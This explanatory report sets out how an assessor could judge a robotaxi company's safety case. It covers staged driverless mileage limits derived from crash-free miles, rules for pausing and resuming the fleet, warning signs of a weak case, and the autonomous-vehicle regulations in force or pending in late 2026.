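A safety case contains claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "our taxis handle trams safely". Evidence is a record that an outsider can inspect, such as the results of 300 simulated tram crossings. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it would have to show that the simulated trams move like the city's real ones and that the simulated camera images are realistic enough. A good case also lists the ways the argument could fail, which engineers call defeaters.

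The company's main claim is that its current release, within its operating domain, will injure people less often than human drivers do. The table divides this into five narrower claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Rests mainly on | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxis stay within their operating domain. | Route checks and tests at the edges of the domain | Simulation | A routing error could still put a car on a freeway, as one did on US 101. |
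| They handle the hazards on the company's list. | First-attempt results on scenarios new to the engineers, with track reruns | Simulation | Simulated people and camera images may be too easy. |
| They have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. | Driverless miles elsewhere and supervised miles here | Live exposure | Most of those miles come from older releases and cities without trams. |
| Conditions nobody listed will seldom cause serious harm. | Hazard analysis, a log of new event types and tests of fallbacks | Judgement | Nobody can count what is missing. |
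| If the company is wrong, it will act before a fault injures many people. | Drills and response times in past incidents | Judgement | Staff may see an alarm and let the cars keep driving. |

If the main claim depends on all five, the assessor should be less confident in it than in any one of them. If the assessor is 95% confident in each, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%, because five 5% doubts add up to 25% when they don't overlap.

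The claims in the last two rows will still rest on judgement, however many more miles the company simulates. The company can make those judgements easier to check by recording who made each one and what would change that person's mind. For the last claim, that might be a drill in which staff take more than an hour to stop the cars.

### UL 4600, SACE and Waymo's reviews

UL 4600, an American standard first published in April 2020, uses a safety case to evaluate autonomous products. Koopman and Wagner emphasise its safety performance indicators, measurements from live operation that the company ties to claims in the case. The taxi company might claim that remote assistants answer 99% of requests within 30 seconds. If the share falls to 95%, that part of the safety case is false and the company has to act, even if nobody has crashed.

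SACE, the University of York's guidance for autonomous systems in complex environments, has eight stages. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) explain in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* that developers use test scenarios to look for hazardous interactions with the surroundings in stage 2, test unusual cases at the boundary of the operating domain in stage 7, and verify the system's behaviour in stage 8. Hodge and her colleagues note that SACE encourages simulation but gives little guidance on how to do it. An assessor who follows SACE therefore has to find a standard for judging simulators elsewhere.

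Waymo described its approach in 2020. Schwall and colleagues explain that the company gathers evidence from simulation, closed courses and public roads, and that it aims to avoid unreasonable risk. After approving a release, Waymo monitors whether the cars meet the metrics it used for the approval, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*.

SACE is most useful before release, because it organizes the search for hazards. UL 4600's indicators matter most afterward, since they can show that a claim has failed before anyone is hurt. Waymo's approach also compares predictions with results, but Waymo does the review itself. An outside assessor would need to see the metrics and their thresholds before release, or the company could choose them to fit the results.

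These approaches still require setting an acceptable level of risk. Koopman and Wagner warn against simply using a national death rate as the target. They want the target to reflect the operating domain and who bears the risk, because a fleet could protect its passengers while putting cyclists in more danger.

### Positive trust balance or proof

Koopman and Wagner describe a circular problem. Only wide deployment can show with confidence that a fleet meets its safety target, but without that confidence nobody can justify wide deployment. Their solution is a "positive trust balance". The company releases the cars when it has good reason to expect them to be safe enough, admits that it could be wrong, and commits to finding out. Four things have to support the decision:

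- as much analysis, simulation and testing as is practicable
- sound engineering, including established safety standards for the conventional software
- feedback from operation, including near misses, which the company uses to correct causes before injuries accumulate
- a strong and transparent safety culture

They warn companies against a culture that accepts poor quality at release because updates can fix it later. Companies also can't use the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse to neglect well-known practices in the rest of the software.

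The approach makes most sense for judging the risk of deaths. A hundred cars would need over a decade to complete RAND's 275 million miles. Without safety drivers, they would expose the public to the same risks as a release, and with safety drivers, the trial would measure the car and driver together. The company would also have to repeat the trial after every update, which Koopman and Wagner expect to be unaffordable. A driving test wouldn't prove the car safe either. Examiners can assume that human candidates have some common sense because of their age and supervised practice, but nobody has comparable experience with software.

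People who demand statistical proof also have a good reason, because outsiders can check it without trusting the company. An expectation of safety comes largely from people who want to launch, and it can be badly wrong, as the FAA's estimate for the Boeing 737 MAX probably was. Safety culture is also hard to measure from outside, as regulators discovered with Cruise.

Requiring proof about injuries is reasonable, because a large fleet can collect enough evidence in about two months. Requiring proof about deaths would rule out every new fleet, including very safe ones. An assessor can therefore rely on a positive trust balance for the first few cars, then require statistical evidence about the more common harms before letting the fleet grow.

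Koopman and Wagner support small pilot deployments but don't calculate how small they should be. RAND's argument for early release doesn't help determine the size, because RAND assumed that everyone knew how safe the cars were on the day of release.

### How many miles each stage allows

The assessor begins by setting a limit, $H$, on the expected number of serious-injury crashes in one stage. The stage must be short enough to respect this limit even if the cars are as dangerous as the evidence allows. After $M$ miles without such a crash, the highest rate not ruled out is $3/M$, so the next stage can have at most

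$$m = \frac{H}{3/M} = \frac{HM}{3}$$

miles. If the company drives them without a serious-injury crash, it adds them to $M$ and calculates the next stage.

Suppose the limit is 0.3 expected serious-injury crashes per stage, and the company has completed a million supervised miles with no such crash, real or in replays of the safety drivers' takeovers. That record is still consistent with a rate of 3 crashes per million miles, so the first driverless stage can be 100,000 miles. If that stage also has no serious-injury crash, the next can be 110,000 miles, and each later stage can be 10% longer than the one before as long as there are still no such crashes.

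Based on Waymo's fleet size and weekly mileage, each of its cars drives roughly 1,000 miles a week. At that rate, 100 cars would complete the first stage in about a week.

| Week | Clean miles so far | Worst rate not ruled out, per million miles | Miles allowed this week | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 million | 3.0 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 8 | 1.9 million | 1.5 | 195,000 | 195 |
| 15 | 3.8 million | 0.79 | 380,000 | 380 |
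| 22 | 7.4 million | 0.41 | 740,000 | 740 |
| 28 | 13.1 million | 0.23 | 1.3 million | 1,310 |

After 28 weeks without a serious-injury crash, the upper bound falls just below 0.21 per million miles, the human benchmark Waymo uses in its current cities. A fleet as safe as Waymo's record suggests would have about an 87% chance of getting that far without one. A fleet five times as dangerous as human drivers would have a 63% chance of a serious-injury crash by the end of week seven, when it would still have fewer than 200 cars.

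A higher limit lets the fleet grow faster. If the assessor allows one expected crash per stage, the fleet can grow by a third each time and reach the human benchmark in 10 stages. With a limit of three, it can double each time and reach the benchmark in four. Conversely, a company that plans to double its total mileage in a single stage is implicitly accepting up to three expected serious-injury crashes in that stage.

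A company that stays under the limit still has to take easy precautions. Hodge and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 introduces the principle of reducing risk until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. Keeping the cars away from schools at drop-off time might prevent only a small part of the expected harm, but it is easy to do.

The first stage depends heavily on the replays. If the assessor trusts them enough to count only half of the supervised miles, the company can start with 50,000 driverless miles. Later stages depend on complete reports, because a week doesn't count as clean until the company knows how badly anyone was hurt.

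A serious-injury crash doesn't always have to end the release, for example if another driver hits a stationary taxi. If this happens at the end of week seven, the multiplier rises from three to 4.7, and the next stage shrinks from 195,000 miles to about 123,000. Letting the release continue after such a crash raises the risk of passing a worse-than-claimed fleet from 5% to about 8%, unless the assessor sets a stricter bound from the start.

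Even the full 28 weeks provide little evidence about deaths. With no fatal crash in 14.4 million miles, the upper bound is about 21 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That is more than nine times the rate for human drivers in the IIHS study, who were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The company still has to rely on judgement for the part of its case that concerns deaths.

### A new release or a new city

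All of this assumes the software stays the same. If the company installs a new release in week 15, the assessor has to decide how many of the 3.8 million clean miles still count. If none count, the company has to go back to supervised driving. If half count, the fleet drops from 380 cars to 190 and needs a little over seven clean weeks to recover.

That penalty accumulates. Over eight clean weeks, the allowed mileage grows by a factor of 2.14. If the company then updates the software and loses half its credit for past miles, the allowed mileage is only 7% higher than it was eight weeks earlier. With an update every eight weeks, the company would need more than four years to reach the human benchmark, even if nothing went wrong. If only 40% of the miles still counted after each update, the fleet would shrink.

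The company therefore has a strong reason to show that an update changes little. It could run both releases on scenarios its engineers have not seen, run the new one in shadow mode, and have an outsider examine the cases where the two behave differently. Even a small doubt about how much has changed can greatly increase the testing needed, as small doubts did in conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor could give more credit for a narrow repair than for a new prediction network, but the behaviour the repair is meant to change still needs its own tests.

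A new city requires separate counts for whatever is new about it, such as trams, because even millions of miles in cities without trams don't show how safely the cars handle them. If the supervised trial included 20,000 encounters with trams and no serious injuries, the upper bound is 1.5 serious injuries per 10,000 encounters. With a separate limit of 0.3 serious injuries for trams, the cars could have 2,000 encounters in the first stage. If the trial included only 5,000 encounters, they could have 500. A fleet that would normally meet 2,000 trams a week would then have to avoid three-quarters of them or keep safety drivers on those streets.

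### Rules for pausing, reversing and resuming

The company should write its stopping rules before the first driverless ride, because after a crash the people who apply them will have customers waiting and may already believe that the cause was a freak event. The table gives a possible set of rules.

| What happens | What the company does at once | What it needs before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| A crash seriously injures someone, and the car may have contributed. | Stops every car with that release. | A known cause, a repair that passes new tests, and a smaller stage |
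| The cars make the same hazardous error twice without hurting anyone. | Keeps them away from the places or conditions involved. | 300 new examples of the situation with no repeat |
| The error returns after a repair. | Puts safety drivers back in those conditions. | Another 300 new examples and an outside review of the first tests |
| Remote staff answer too slowly. | Takes cars off the road until the queue clears. | A rehearsal in which every car asks for help at once |
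| Crash reports or logs are missing. | Stops the fleet from growing. | The missing records |

By the zero-failure rule, 300 examples without the error show that the car now makes it in fewer than 1% of such situations. Most of these rules restrict the fleet instead of stopping it, because stopping safe cars can also lead to deaths.

The rules should also name someone who can stop the cars without asking permission. At OpenAI, an alert before the Hugging Face breach didn't stop the test.

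Reversing, or going back to an earlier release, can be faster than writing a repair, but it only helps if the earlier release doesn't have the fault. Waymo's school-bus errors followed a change in its August 2025 release, so going back to the previous version may have been a reasonable temporary choice, though it would also have brought back any faults that the August release had fixed. The company should keep an older release ready and test it with current maps, or it may find during an emergency that the older release is unusable.

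Regulators and companies could also agree in advance on the conditions for resuming. For California's freeway ban on Waymo, the condition could be that the cars pass a set number of new lane closures without error.

### Signs of a weak case

A company that moves a threshold after seeing the result has changed the test. Suppose it planned to pass a fleet only if there were no failures, but then accepts one. A fleet whose true failure rate is just high enough that the test should reject it now has about a 20% chance of passing instead of 5%. The same thing happens less visibly when the company decides after a crash that it was unavoidable and doesn't count it. The assessor should ask for the dated test plan and the original rule for excluding crashes.

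The assessor can compare a list of the events that engineers used to check the simulator against reality with a list of the events that matter most to the safety claim. If the first list is mostly lane changes and the second is mostly wrong-way drivers and floods, even excellent statistics on how accurately the simulator reproduces ordinary traffic are little evidence that it reproduces wrong-way drivers and floods accurately.

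An easy way to check a repair is to compare the dates of the fault and the test scenarios. If the latest scenarios are older than the fault, the company has no evidence from new variants of it. A statement that every car has received the update shows only that the installation worked. Waymo's school-bus violations continued after the company had called its repair complete.

After months of driving, some doubts on the list should be gone and new ones should have appeared. If the list is the same as on the first day, the company probably isn't using its safety case to make decisions.

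### Legal requirements in December 2026

The draft UN Regulation No. 185 comes closest to requiring this kind of case, but it isn't in force yet. After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) also gives a January date.

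Countries that apply the regulation will recognise one another's approvals. The EU, Japan and South Korea work under this agreement, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The parallel global technical regulation has the same technical foundation but doesn't bind anyone directly. Countries including the United States, China and Canada can use it as a template for their own rules.

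Both drafts require a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The taxi company's main claim would not meet this standard, because its benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. The global draft doesn't set a single performance figure, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The company and the authority would therefore have to agree on numbers such as the limit for each stage.

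Manufacturers also have to show that their simulation, track tests and road tests are credible, and to report critical and significant occurrences after release, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. An amendment to the global text, proposed two weeks before the vote, would make them document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary. The same proposal covers recorded images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, that period would have included the moment Uber's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact.

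rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* lists further duties in the draft, including numerical error estimates and an explanation of any difference between simulated and real results. rFpro sells simulation software, so it has an interest in presenting the requirements as demanding. Another proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, would let the assessor request variations on the manufacturer's scenarios, including some outside the operating domain. This would make it harder for a company to pass by practising on a fixed set of tests.

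The EU already has rules for approving fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a safety management system, sets criteria for accepting results from virtual tests, and requires manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use. The EU's Joint Research Centre has published guidance with an appendix on judging the credibility of virtual testing tools.

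In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard, and leaves much of the technical detail to later regulations. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Shoosmiths expects international standards to be central to that detail.

California's rules already work in stages, with separate permits for testing and for commercial service. The state requires 50,000 supervised miles before driverless testing. If those miles include no serious-injury crash, they rule out only rates above 60 such crashes per million miles, nearly 300 times Waymo's human benchmark. If the limit were 0.3 expected crashes, that evidence would justify a first stage of only 5,000 driverless miles. The state also requires companies to report their mileage and events such as system failures and stranded cars.

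The US had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, so no such rule required companies to submit a safety case or validate a simulator before release. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) notes that the federal regulator, NHTSA, does require reports of crashes involving injury, death or significant property damage. NHTSA also receives recall filings. In January, it asked for public comments on the draft global text. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that once the text becomes a global regulation, each country in that agreement should start the process of adopting some or all of it, or explain in writing why it can't.
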